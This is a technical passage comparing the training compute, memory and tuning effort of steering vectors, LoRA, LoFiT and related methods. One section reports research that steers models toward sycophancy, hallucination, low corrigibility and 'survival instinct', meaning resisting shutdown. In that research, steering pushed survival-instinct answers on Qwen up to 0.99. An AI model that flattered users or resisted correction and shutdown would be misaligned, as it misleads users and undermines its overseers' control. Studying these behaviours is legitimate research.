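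The contrastive vector in the last row is the difference between hidden states from contrasting texts, so computing it requires only forward passes. These can stop at layer 20, which reduces the compute to 2*N* × 20/32 = 1.25*N*. Extraction also needs only one pass through the examples, whereas training usually makes several. On the same text, training a vector for three epochs would take 6.6 times as much compute as extracting one, although both methods produce 4,096 values. The number of epochs can easily affect total compute more than the differences in the table do. LoReFT's 12 epochs on arithmetic used four times the compute of its 3-epoch rerun, with the same parameter count.

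### What fills the memory

A training run has to keep four things in memory:

- the model's weights, frozen or not
- activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass
- a gradient for each trainable parameter
- the optimiser state, which for the widely used Adam optimiser is two running averages per trainable parameter

Training fewer parameters reduces the memory needed for gradients and optimiser state. It doesn't reduce the memory needed for the model's weights, and activation memory depends mostly on model size, batch size and text length.

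Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Efficiency Is Not Memory Efficiency*, measured peak memory for six methods on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that varies the rank between matrices. IA3 multiplies activations by trained vectors. Prefix tuning and prompt tuning train vectors that act like extra tokens before the prompt. The researchers' own method, LARS, averages the hidden states of a whole text before computing its edit, so it needs to store less. The table gives averages over several datasets.

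| Method | Share of parameters trained | Llama, commonsense: memory | Accuracy | Qwen, long documents: memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.45% | 19.1 GB | 76.2 | 52.1 GB | 67.4 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.45% | 16.1 GB | 75.8 | 46.7 GB | 67.6 |
| IA3 | 0.01% | 19.8 GB | 71.7 | 53.0 GB | 62.0 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.03% | 13.5 GB | 39.2 | 38.9 GB | 26.0 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.003% | 14.3 GB | 40.8 | 39.0 GB | 25.9 |
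| LARS | 0.67% | 13.6 GB | 75.6 | 38.3 GB | 67.2 |

IA3 trains about 1/45 as many parameters as LoRA but used slightly more memory on both models. LARS trains the most parameters but used over a quarter less memory than LoRA. Prefix and prompt tuning also saved memory but scored far lower than the other methods.

Tenison and colleagues were promoting a method designed to save memory, but their comparison between IA3 and LoRA doesn't depend on that method. The result does vary with the hardware. When they trained on a CPU with texts of 1,024 tokens, IA3 needed 19.8 GB of memory and LoRA needed 32.3 GB. A method with fewer trainable parameters can therefore use either less memory or more.

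Their breakdown for LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B shows why. The activation figures are estimates.

| Component | Texts of 512 tokens | Texts of 5,120 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 4.94 GB | 4.94 GB |
| The base model's activations | 1.38 GB | 13.84 GB |
| Activations that LoRA adds | 2.22 GB | 22.2 GB |
| LoRA's weights, gradients and optimiser state | 0.09 GB | 0.09 GB |

With full fine-tuning, the gradients and optimiser state for this model would take about 14.8 GB at the same precision. LoRA removes nearly all of that. Replacing LoRA with a single vector could save at most another 0.09 GB of parameter-related memory, which is about 1% of the total for the shorter texts and 0.2% for the longer ones.

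Activations also dominated memory use in earlier experiments. *Make Pre-trained Model Reversible* (2023) tested several lightweight fine-tuning methods on BERT-base, a small text classifier, with batches of 64. Each method trained less than 1% of the parameters but needed more than 75% of the activation memory of full fine-tuning.

None of these measurements includes a steering vector or ReFT. IA3 is the most similar method in the study by Tenison and colleagues, but it probably uses more memory than a steering vector. IA3 trains multipliers, and the gradient for a multiplier depends on the activation it multiplies, so training has to store that activation, which isn't necessary for an added vector. Training a vector at layer 20 also requires no stored activations from the first 20 layers. The frozen layers above it still have to save activations, because backpropagation needs them to compute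 gradients through attention and other nonlinear steps.

*LoRA-FA* (2023) shows that the form of an edit can greatly affect training memory. It freezes the first of LoRA's two matrices and trains only the second, so training doesn't need to store the first matrix's full-width input. On Llama2-7B, LoRA-FA used 52.2 GB, while ordinary LoRA exceeded the 80 GB available. A trained steering vector might save a similar amount of memory for a similar reason, but this would need to be measured.

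Gradient checkpointing also reduces memory, but it increases compute, because it discards most activations during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. In tests by Tenison and colleagues, it cut LoRA's total activation memory for 5,120-token texts from about 36 GB to 2.1 GB. The recomputation adds up to one more forward pass, which raises LoRA's compute from 4*N* to about 6*N* per token, the same as full fine-tuning without checkpointing. For the vector at layer 20, only the upper 12 layers need recomputing, so compute rises from 2.75*N* to 3.5*N*. If a paper reports memory with checkpointing but compute without it, the two figures describe different runs.

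### The savings that are real

Small optimiser states can make training possible on hardware that lacks the memory for full fine-tuning. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment with LLaMA2-7B in which full fine-tuning needed about 60 GB of memory and LoRA about 23 GB. Someone with a single 24 GB consumer graphics card could therefore train the model with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning.

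LoRA was also 1.9 times as fast in that experiment, more than the 1.5 times predicted from FLOP counts. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a speed-up of only 1.33 times. FLOPs per token are a rough guide to training time and can overestimate or underestimate the speed-up.

The consumer-card experiment used a batch size of 1, which keeps activations small and so favours methods that reduce other memory use. As batches grow, activations become the main bottleneck, according to *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* (2025).

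Training only a vector also makes checkpoints smaller. These are copies of the trained values that researchers save during a run so that they can recover from a crash or go back to an earlier version. With full fine-tuning, each checkpoint is as large as the model itself, before counting the optimiser state. Checkpoints of a single vector are so small that researchers can keep all of them.

Adila and colleagues claim that steering avoids much of the memory overhead of updating weights. Compared with full fine-tuning, steering does save memory on gradients, optimiser state and checkpoints. The claim is much weaker against LoRA, which already needs little memory for gradients and optimiser state.

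### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Trainable-parameter counts understate training compute most in reinforcement learning (RL). For reasoning tasks, the model generates several attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The model has to generate every rollout before the optimiser can make an update, even if that update changes only a vector.

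*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one steering vector at the end of every layer in this way. It compared the vectors with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning on four models and two sets of maths problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the vectors contain 131,072 values, or 0.0016% of the model, while rank-4 LoRA trains 18 times as many. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training on its training set.

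| Model | Rollouts per problem | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The vectors achieve most of the improvement, but they score 5 to 7 points below full fine-tuning on three of the four models. On MATH, a harder set, they score 6.9 points above full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B and below it on the other three models.

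All three methods used the same number of rollouts for a given model. At 128 rollouts per problem, one pass through the 8,790 GSM8K training problems requires over 1.1 million solutions. The researchers trained on 16 H100 GPUs, for about 2.5 hours with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 9 hours with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They report 9 and 120 hours for the Llama models but label both as the instruct version; the longer time presumably belongs to the base model, which used 128 rollouts per problem. Training therefore took between 40 and 1,920 GPU-hours, depending on the model. The paper doesn't separate these times by method, so its figures don't show how much time the vectors saved.

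Judging by FLOP counts, training a vector at every layer takes about a quarter less compute than full fine-tuning, including rollouts, and only 1% less than LoRA. Generating a rollout takes about 2*N* FLOPs per token with any of these methods. Training on it adds 6*N* for full fine-tuning, 4*N* for LoRA and 3.94*N* for the vectors, for totals of 8*N*, 6*N* and 5.94*N*. Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering vectors drastically reduce both compute and storage requirements. The parameter count supports the storage claim, but the compute claim would need timings for each method.

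A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), trained just one vector at one layer. Each training step used 128 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the model wrote 2,048 solutions for every update to a few thousand numbers. Each layer needed its own training run. No single-layer vector performed as well as vectors at all layers when the models sampled their answers at random, although several did when the models always chose the most likely token.

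The last-layer vector on Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model. It mainly made the answer more likely to begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, instead of using the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points with no training, about three quarters of the vector's gain. However, the researchers had needed the RL run to discover this, and the effect was weaker on Llama.

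Training steering vectors can also require compute for an earlier RL run. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) first trained a teacher model with RL, then trained steering vectors, one for each of several layers, to make the untrained model imitate the teacher. The vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's improvement on most tasks. Fixed vectors did much worse at imitating teachers that hadn't come from RL, and worked poorly near the last layer. The aim was to understand what RL changes inside a model, not to find an efficient way to adapt one. Any claim that the vectors are an efficient method should also count the teacher's entire RL run, because the vectors' parameter count includes none of the teacher's parameters.

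## LoFiT: parameters trained to choose attention heads and then discarded

LoFiT, short for localized fine-tuning (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024), trains one set of parameters to find out which attention heads to edit, discards that set, and then trains a much smaller one to make the edits. It keeps less than a tenth of the values it trains, whereas the steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained keep all of theirs.

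### The two stages

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each gathering information from earlier tokens in its own way. Llama 2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. For every token, each head outputs a vector *z* of 128 numbers. The layer joins the 32 heads' outputs into a vector of 4,096 numbers, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the hidden state.

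In the first stage, LoFiT gives every head a vector *A* of 128 scaling factors and replaces the head's output with

(1 + *A*) ⊙ *z*

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The factors start close to zero, so the model at first behaves almost as before. Training then adjusts them while the model's weights stay frozen, and a penalty on their size pushes most of them back towards zero. A head whose *A* grows long is one that the task needs to change. LoFiT ranks the heads by the length of *A*, keeps the top *K* and throws all the scaling factors away.

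The second stage starts again from the original model and trains a bias vector *v* for each chosen head, which now outputs *z* + *v*. LoFiT adds these biases at every token, including those the model generates. Because the output matrix is linear, the biases in a layer together add one fixed vector to that layer's attention output. LoFiT is therefore a form of steering, with trained vectors at the layers that contain chosen heads.

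### Parameters trained and parameters kept

On Llama 2-7B, the first stage trains 128 scaling factors for each of 1,024 attention heads, or 131,072 in total. For the comparison with LoRA, Yin and colleagues kept 96 heads, about 10% of the total, so the second stage trained 96 × 128 = 12,288 biases. The headline parameter count includes only these biases. A sparser version keeps 32 heads and 4,096 biases, as many values as one full-width steering vector, and discards 97% of the parameters it trained.

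The table compares the two counts with those of the other methods in the paper, including RED, which rescales and shifts hidden states.

| Method on Llama 2-7B | Parameters kept | Multiple of LoFiT's kept count | Multiple of LoFiT's trained count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, 96 heads | 12,288 (143,360 trained) | 1 | 1 |
| RED | 262,144 | 21 | 1.8 |
| ReFT, rank 8 | 2,097,408 | 171 | 15 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 4,194,304 | 341 | 29 |

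The abstract claims that LoFiT modifies 20 to 200 times fewer parameters than the other methods. A footnote discloses the first stage and points out that LoFiT is still ahead with both stages counted, at half of RED's total and 3% of LoRA's. That is correct, although the advantage over RED shrinks from 21-fold to less than twofold. (LoRA's count is itself less than a thirteenth of the one in *ReFT*'s tables, because Yin and colleagues used rank 8 on two matrices per layer instead of rank 32 on five.)

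For a user who stores many behaviours, 12,288 is the right parameter count, since the scaling factors aren't needed again. But producing them takes an extra training run. Both stages use the same training examples, and the paper gives only one number of epochs per task for the two stages. If each stage ran for that number, LoFiT went through the data twice as often as LoRA did. The first stage has to send gradients back to the first layer, which takes about 4*N* FLOPs per token, the same as LoRA. The second can stop at the lowest chosen head and uses between 2*N* and 4*N*. A complete LoFiT run would then take 1.5 to 2 times the compute of a LoRA run and produce a file 341 times smaller.

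### Results against LoRA, RED and ReFT

Yin and colleagues used very small training sets. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the true answer the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability the model gives to true answers. MQuAKE tests reasoning from an invented fact, and CLUTRR tests whether the model can work out how two characters in a story are related. The other four tasks cover commonsense (SIQA), school science (ARC), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and word problems. Training lasted three epochs on SIQA, ARC and BoolQ and five on the rest, except that ReFT was trained for five epochs on every task. The scores for Llama 2-7B are averages over two random seeds.

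| Task | Training examples | LoFiT | LoRA | RED | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 326 | 56.3 | 52.6 | 56.3 | 48.6 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 326 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| MQuAKE | 134 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| CLUTRR | 300 | 92.0 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| SIQA | 100 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 58.1 |
| ARC, harder set | 100 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| BoolQ | 100 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 80.1 |
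| SVAMP | 350 | 52.3 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 52.7 |

LoFiT averages 74.1 across the first four rows, compared with 72.6 for LoRA. LoFiT is also ahead on Llama 2-13B (75.6 to 75.1) but behind on Gemma-7B (75.9 to 77.1). On the last four tasks, it trails LoRA by 1.3 points with both Llama models. The paper calls the methods comparable, which seems fair for averages over two seeds.

ReFT has the lowest average over the first four rows with every model, and trails LoFiT by 3.6 points on Llama 2-7B. The deficit comes almost entirely from TruthfulQA, which supplies two of the four scores. On MQuAKE and CLUTRR alone, ReFT is within half a point of LoFiT on all three models, and slightly ahead on two.

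### What choosing the heads contributes

Yin and colleagues tested the first stage by training biases on about 3% of the heads and varying how they chose those heads. One alternative came from ITI (inference-time intervention), a steering method that trains a small classifier on each head's output to tell true from false answers and picks the heads with the most accurate classifiers. The averages below cover TruthfulQA (MC1), MQuAKE and CLUTRR on three models.

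| How the heads were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoFiT's scaling factors | 73.4 |
| ITI's classifiers | 71.9 |
| Largest biases after training biases on all heads | 69.9 |
| At random | 69.4 |
| Whole layers, by classifier | 67.2 |

Learned head selection scores 4 points higher on average than random selection. The gain is 6.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on MQuAKE, but only 0.5 on CLUTRR, where random heads did better than learned ones on Llama 2-13B.

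Training the biases matters much more than choosing which heads to put them on. On Llama 2-7B, ITI with untrained vectors averages 45.4 on these three scores. Training biases on random heads raises the average to 68.8, and training them on the heads LoFiT selects raises it to 73.7, so selection accounts for about a sixth of the improvement over ITI. This ablation used 3% of the heads, so it doesn't measure how much selection contributes at the 10% used in the comparison with LoRA, where a random draw would include more of the useful heads.

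Attention heads selected for one task don't transfer well to another. On TruthfulQA, heads chosen for a different task lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points, and sometimes did worse than randomly chosen heads. Users therefore have to repeat the first stage for each behaviour, but not for each seed, because two runs on the same task picked roughly the same heads.

### How much tuning each method received

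Yin and colleagues report that ReFT was very sensitive to its settings, including batch size. They ran a grid search for it on each dataset over layers, rank, token positions, learning rate and batch size. Their search for LoRA was much smaller. After preliminary trials of rank, scaling and choice of matrices, they used one LoRA setup throughout and tuned only the learning rate on each dataset. For LoFiT, they ran a grid search over the strength of the size penalty and the learning rate of each stage.

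The paper lists the settings selected for each dataset but not the candidates they were selected from. For a rough comparison, the last column below counts the different values selected for each setting across the datasets and multiplies those counts. This assumes that every dataset had the same grid and that the grid contained only those values.

| Method | Settings searched on each dataset | Different winning values | Combinations |
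|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | learning rate | 4 | 4 |
| RED | learning rate | 5 | 5 |
| LoFiT, 10% of heads | penalty, two learning rates | 3, 3, 3 | 27 |
| ReFT | layers, rank, positions, learning rate, batch size | 1, 3, 3, 4, 2 | 72 |

The ReFT row leaves out the batch size of 2 used for BoolQ's long passages. ReFT's grid must have been larger than the table shows, because editing all layers worked best every time and the table omits the rejected choices of layers.

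This is unusually generous treatment for a rival method, so a weak development set is a likelier cause of ReFT's low TruthfulQA scores than neglect. With 82 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a search over dozens of configurations can easily pick a mediocre one. For all three models, the configuration selected on TruthfulQA edits only the first and last tokens, although *ReFT* advises that editing several positions brings significant gains. LoFiT's configuration was selected on the same questions, but LoFiT edits every position by design, so the search did not have to select positions.

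LoRA may have been tuned too little. It kept a batch size of 8 on most tasks, while ReFT could use 8 or 16. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) finds that some LoRA variants owe their reported advantages to poorly chosen batch sizes, and that plain LoRA is a very strong baseline under good conditions. LoFiT's batch size was also fixed, so it isn't clear whether LoRA or LoFiT would have gained more from tuning it.

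LoFiT also needed a value for *K*. Yin and colleagues trained biases on different shares of the heads for MQuAKE and CLUTRR, and test accuracy leveled off when they used between 10% and 20% of the heads. Their choice of 10% therefore drew on test results for two of the tasks in the main comparison. The plateau leaves little to gain from choosing *K* on test data, but a separate development set would have been cleaner.

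### Whether learned selection saves a sweep

LoFiT's first stage scores all 1,024 attention heads in a single training run. Trying each head separately would take 1,024 runs, and trying one layer at a time would take 32. Although the first stage's parameters are discarded, training them takes far less compute than a manual sweep.

The comparison changes if the alternative is an automatic method that uses less compute, such as ITI. ITI's classifiers have 129 values per head, or 132,096 in total, slightly more than LoFiT has scaling factors, and the user discards them too. But collecting the data for them takes only a forward pass, which on the same text is about a tenth of the compute of five epochs of LoFiT's first stage. The extra training added 1.5 points on average. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) found that a low-compute estimate of each head's direct effect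 on the output picked essentially the same heads as a method that needed full gradients, and that random heads did substantially worse. It studied conflicts between instructions, so the result may not hold for LoFiT's tasks, but it suggests that good selection doesn't always require training.

The first stage also added its own settings to tune. If the grid had the 27 combinations estimated above, a search would need 9 selection runs and 27 bias runs per dataset, nine times as many as the 4 runs for LoRA, to produce a much smaller file. The search would still take little compute because the datasets are tiny. For CLUTRR, 36 runs of five epochs process 54,000 examples, about a third of one epoch on the commonsense set used for LoReFT. A script in the *LoFiT* code runs both stages and the evaluation with one command, but according to the code page, different models and datasets might need specific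 settings.

### Later methods for choosing heads

In *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) criticise LoFiT for leaving *K* to manual tuning and for choosing heads with multipliers but editing them with biases. Their method, JoLA, trains a scaling vector and a bias for every head at once, along with gates that turn off the edits to unneeded heads. With 200 examples per task, JoLA averaged 70.6 on commonsense questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 66.6 for LoRA and 56.2 for LoFiT. The baseline scores are averages over five settings instead of the best one, which penalises methods that need tuning. LoFiT's settings came from a list with learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.005, whereas the rates chosen for the biases in the LoFiT paper were all at least 0.005. The result is stronger evidence that LoFiT does poorly without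 a search over settings than that JoLA beats a tuned LoFiT.

JoLA's parameter count has the same ambiguity. Lai and colleagues report it as 0.0002% of the model, or about 16,000 values, but the vectors JoLA trains for all 1,024 heads contain 262,144 values. For LoFiT, they report 0.002% in the paper's introduction, 0.0002% in an appendix, and 0.0035% in their conference slides. The appendix figure fits the biases that LoFiT keeps. The introduction's figure is close to the roughly 0.0018% that LoFiT's two stages train together, though it may just be a slip.

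Some newer methods use more compute to select heads. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate small autoencoder on each head's outputs to rank the heads and help set how strongly to steer each one. Each autoencoder takes about 50 seconds to train, so 1,024 heads take 14 hours one after another, though they can be trained in parallel. Replacing LoFiT's heads with these raised MC1 on TruthfulQA by 1.3 to 1.5 points on three Llama models. The headline parameter count for the finished biases would be the same with either selection method.

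*LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) uses no training. It scores each head by how well a few word directions related to the behaviour can reconstruct the head's output, and keeps the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the mean. This rule also sets *K*, at 41 or 42 heads on Mistral-7B, so only the steering strength has to be swept. LocUS cut a toxicity score on Mistral-7B from 0.237 to 0.020, compared with 0.102 for ITI. It failed to reduce sycophancy on Llama-8B, and it often made the text less fluent. The experiments don't include LoFiT, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy users lose by skipping the training.

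## Contrastive steering vectors: the sweep over layers and strengths

Contrastive steering vectors have no trainable parameters, but users still have to choose which layer to steer and how strongly. Most users choose both by trial and error, and this search often takes far more compute than making the vectors.

### The difference-in-means vector

The most common contrastive vector is the difference in means. It works like activation addition, except that it averages over many pairs of texts instead of using just one. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, built such vectors for five behaviours:

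- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts
- hallucination, or making things up instead of rejecting a false premise
- corrigibility, or accepting correction and retraining
- survival instinct, or resisting being switched off
- myopic reward, or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later

Each behaviour has a set of questions with two possible answers. For example, one question offers a quiz with a $1 prize today or a $2 prize in a week, and choosing today counts as myopic.

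The model reads each of 300 training questions twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. The user takes the hidden state at the answer letter each time and averages the differences:

*v* = (1/300) Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻)

Here *a*ᵢ⁺ is the hidden state for question *i* with the matching answer, and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the one with the other answer. The matching answer is equally likely to be A or B, so the effect of the letters mostly cancels out. A forward pass computes hidden states at every layer, so 600 passes are enough to build one vector per layer. To steer the model on a new question, the user adds α*v* to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model picks a letter.

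### 110 steered runs per behaviour

Hundia and colleagues swept 22 layers (10 to 31) and five strengths (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10), or 110 steered runs per behaviour. Each run covers 50 validation questions, so choosing one configuration takes 5,500 forward passes, about nine times as many as building the vectors takes. They repeated the sweep for five behaviours on three models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B), totalling 1,650 runs and 82,500 passes.

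The researchers chose the 22 layers by leaving out layers that had responded poorly to steering in earlier work. Sweeping all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take 160 runs per behaviour.

The whole 110-run sweep still takes less compute than one short LoRA run. Training a LoRA for three epochs on 1,000 texts of similar length would take 3,000 forward and backward passes at 4*N* FLOPs per token, the equivalent of 6,000 forward passes, and a LoRA user would normally need several runs to choose a learning rate. The sweep could use even less compute because the vector affects only the last token of the prompt. A program could process each question once, save the KV cache, and recompute just that token for each configuration.

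### Choosing layers by d′

To shorten the sweep, Hundia and colleagues used the discriminability index, *d*′, which measures how cleanly the two groups of training examples separate along the steering vector at a given layer. Braun and colleagues had introduced it to predict which datasets would produce effective steering vectors.

The calculation starts with the midpoint μ between the average hidden states of the two groups. Each training example *a* then gets a position on the line through both averages:

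κ = 2(*a* − μ)·*v* / ‖*v*‖²

This scale puts the average matching example at +1 and the average non-matching example at −1. The index is the distance between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

*d*′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

The numerator is always 2, so only the spread varies from layer to layer. A spread of 0.65 gives a *d*′ of about 3.1. The user already has these hidden states from building the vectors, so ranking the layers needs no more forward passes.

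A high *d*′ means that the hidden states carry information about the behaviour, but later layers may not use that information to produce the answer. To test whether a high *d*′ predicts successful steering, Hundia and colleagues steered only at the layers with the highest *d*′ and calculated how much of the full sweep's improvement over the unsteered model this recovered. They used the validation questions to choose the strengths and the best of the top three layers, and they report accuracy on 50 separate test questions.

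| Layers tried | Steered runs | Median share of the best gain | Median accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest *d*′ | 5 | 83% | 0.04 |
| Three highest *d*′ | 15 | 97% | 0.02 |
| All 22 | 110 | 100% | 0 |

Trying three layers cuts the number of runs by 86% and usually loses little accuracy. But in five of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the top three layers recovered 75% of the gain or less.

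Hallucination was the hardest behaviour. On Gemma, the full sweep raised the share of answers showing it from 0.32 to 0.96, but the top three layers reached only 0.76. On Llama, the full sweep reached 0.80, the top three layers 0.66 and the top layer alone 0.48. Hallucination examples had a *d*′ of 5 to 6 at their best-separated layer, much higher than examples of sycophancy or survival instinct, so clean separation in the training data didn't ensure a good choice of layer. For sycophancy on Llama, steering at the layers with the highest *d*′ lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.82, and the full sweep raised it only to 0.88, a gain of one question out of 50.

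*TopoSteer* (2026) proposes another way to rank layers without steering, using a geometric score computed from the hidden states used to build the vectors. The computation grows with *N*²*d*, where *N* is the number of examples and *d* is the model's width. For 300 examples and a width of 4,096, that is on the order of 400 million operations per layer, much less than running LLaMA-7B on a single token.

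Neither score determines the steering strength, so Hundia and colleagues still tried all five strengths at each layer they kept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests a way to narrow the search over strengths. The user first finds the largest strength that doesn't make the output break down, for instance by making the model ignore the prompt. Within that limit, the user picks the strength that expresses the concept most without reducing the text's predictability too much. Measuring predictability doesn't require a judge, although measuring the concept in free text may.

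*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar shortcut for robot-control models, which it steered with a matrix instead of a vector. Its rules for narrowing the choice of layers and settings recovered 93% of the best possible performance while testing only 3% to 8% of the grid.

### Free-text answers and judging

A multiple-choice trial needs only one token per question, and a program can check the answer. A free-text trial needs full answers and a judge to score them. Hundia and colleagues repeated their experiment with free-text answers, using 128 training pairs, 32 validation pairs and 32 test pairs per behaviour. They wrote system prompts that told the model to show the behaviour or its opposite, and used the model's answers as training pairs.

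The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored every steered answer separately for behaviour and fluency. The fluency score is necessary because strong steering can produce nonsense that still scores well on the target behaviour. At a strength of 10, for example, Gemma kept repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" The judge gave this answer zero for fluency but +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers therefore rejected any configuration in which more than three of the 32 answers failed the fluency check.

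The full sweep takes 110 × 32 = 3,520 answers and 7,040 judge scores per behaviour, compared with 256 answers to build the vectors. Sweeping three layers instead of 22 reduces this to 480 answers and 960 scores. This is the same 86% reduction as before, but it saves much more computation here because each answer takes hundreds of tokens and two calls to another model.

Free-text answers also add a setting to the search: where to take the hidden state from, since there is no single answer letter. Hundia and colleagues compared three options: the average over all answer tokens, the last answer token, and the last token of the prompt (with the system prompt included).

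| Source of the hidden states | Gain recovered by the top layer | Gain recovered by the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

These are medians, and some combinations did much worse. With vectors from the prompt, Llama's hallucination score reached 0.97 in the full sweep but only 0.60 at the top three layers. With vectors from the last answer token, *d*′ was highest at layers 24 to 30 for three behaviours on Qwen, but steering worked best at layers 14 to 18.

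The source of the hidden states sometimes mattered more than the layer. For survival instinct on Qwen, the best vector averaged over the answer scored 0.45, barely above the unsteered 0.39, while the best vector from the prompt scored 0.99. A user who tried only averages over the answer would have concluded that the behaviour couldn't be steered. Comparing *d*′ across sources doesn't solve this problem. Vectors from the prompt had by far the highest values (maxima of 15.6 to 29.3, compared with at most 6.9 for averages over the answer), but choosing the layer with the highest *d*′ worked less reliably for them. Someone who doesn't know the best source in advance may need three sweeps, which total 10,560 answers per behaviour.

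The researchers also tested whether they could replace the judge with a check of whether a steered answer's hidden state fell on the positive side of the line. In the multiple-choice setting, this check was almost perfect for three of the five behaviours and barely better than chance for the other two. It was unreliable for free text, where replacing the judge would save the most.

### Searching with a budget of 50 trials

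Instead of testing a shortened fixed list, a search can use the results of earlier trials to guide later ones. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as an optimisation problem with a limited number of trials. "Rank-1" means that the method uses a single vector. The paper defines the utility *U*(ℓ, α) of steering at layer ℓ with strength α as the average of two judge scores from 0 to 100, one for how strongly the answer expresses the concept and one for how coherent the answer is.

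The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and covered 20 concepts, from general styles such as humorous or professional to narrow themes such as constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, the model generated 1,000 answers to build the vectors, one positive and one negative for each combination of five prompt pairs and 100 questions. Each trial required another 100 answers, so a search of 50 trials produced 5,000.

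Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and the researchers allowed nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5, giving 720 possible configurations. They searched these with an automatic optimiser that tries more configurations near those that have scored well. On Gemma 3 27B, the optimiser needed about 15 trials on average to beat a fixed grid of 39 configurations.

The researchers measured search effort as the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility found in the same run. To reduce it, they ranked the layers by how closely the difference vectors pointed in the same direction at the last prompt token, and let the optimiser search only the top 15. They limited each search to 50 trials and repeated it with three random seeds.

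On average, the number of trials to reach 95% fell from 13.7 to 8.2, which Robertson and colleagues report as a 39.8% reduction. The best utility found changed by only 0.16 points on average and improved in 58% of runs. But the restriction noticeably worsened results for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. The researchers could anticipate many of these failures by comparing the layer ranking at the last prompt token with one based on the answer tokens. When the two rankings disagreed, searching the top layers from both cut the number of failures to four.

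To save 40% of their compute, users would have to stop the search early and risk missing a better configuration. They can only tell that trial 8 reached 95% of the best result after seeing the rest of the run. The number of trials also varied widely, with standard deviations of 10.7 without the restriction and 8.0 with it.

The threshold is easier to reach for concepts that are hard to steer. A fluent answer with no trace of the concept scores about 100 for coherence and 0 for the concept, so its utility is about 50. If the best configuration scores 60, the threshold is 95% of that, or 57, which requires only 7 of the 10 points gained. If the best scores 90, the threshold is 85.5, which requires 35.5 of the 40 points gained. Hundia and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the unsteered score before calculating how much of the gain they recovered.

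Robertson and colleagues report that a trial on Llama 3.3 70B took about five minutes on two GPUs, plus half a minute of judging on another. At that rate, a 50-trial search takes about 9 GPU-hours, while testing all 720 configurations would take about 126. The whole study used an estimated 4,000 GPU-hours, of which about 3,300 went into steering trials and judging and only about 50 into making the vectors. A user with a single concept would need far fewer trials than the study ran, so the ratio of search time to vector-making time would be lower.

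### Why some concepts need more trials

Some concepts are harder to search for because the vector that would work best depends on the question. Robertson and colleagues measure this with what they call concept granularity:

*G* = γ / *A*

*A* is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of difference vectors, and γ is the average for pairs that come from the same question. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A granularity well above 1 means that the vectors point in similar directions within each question but in different directions across questions. Their average may then not suit any question well.

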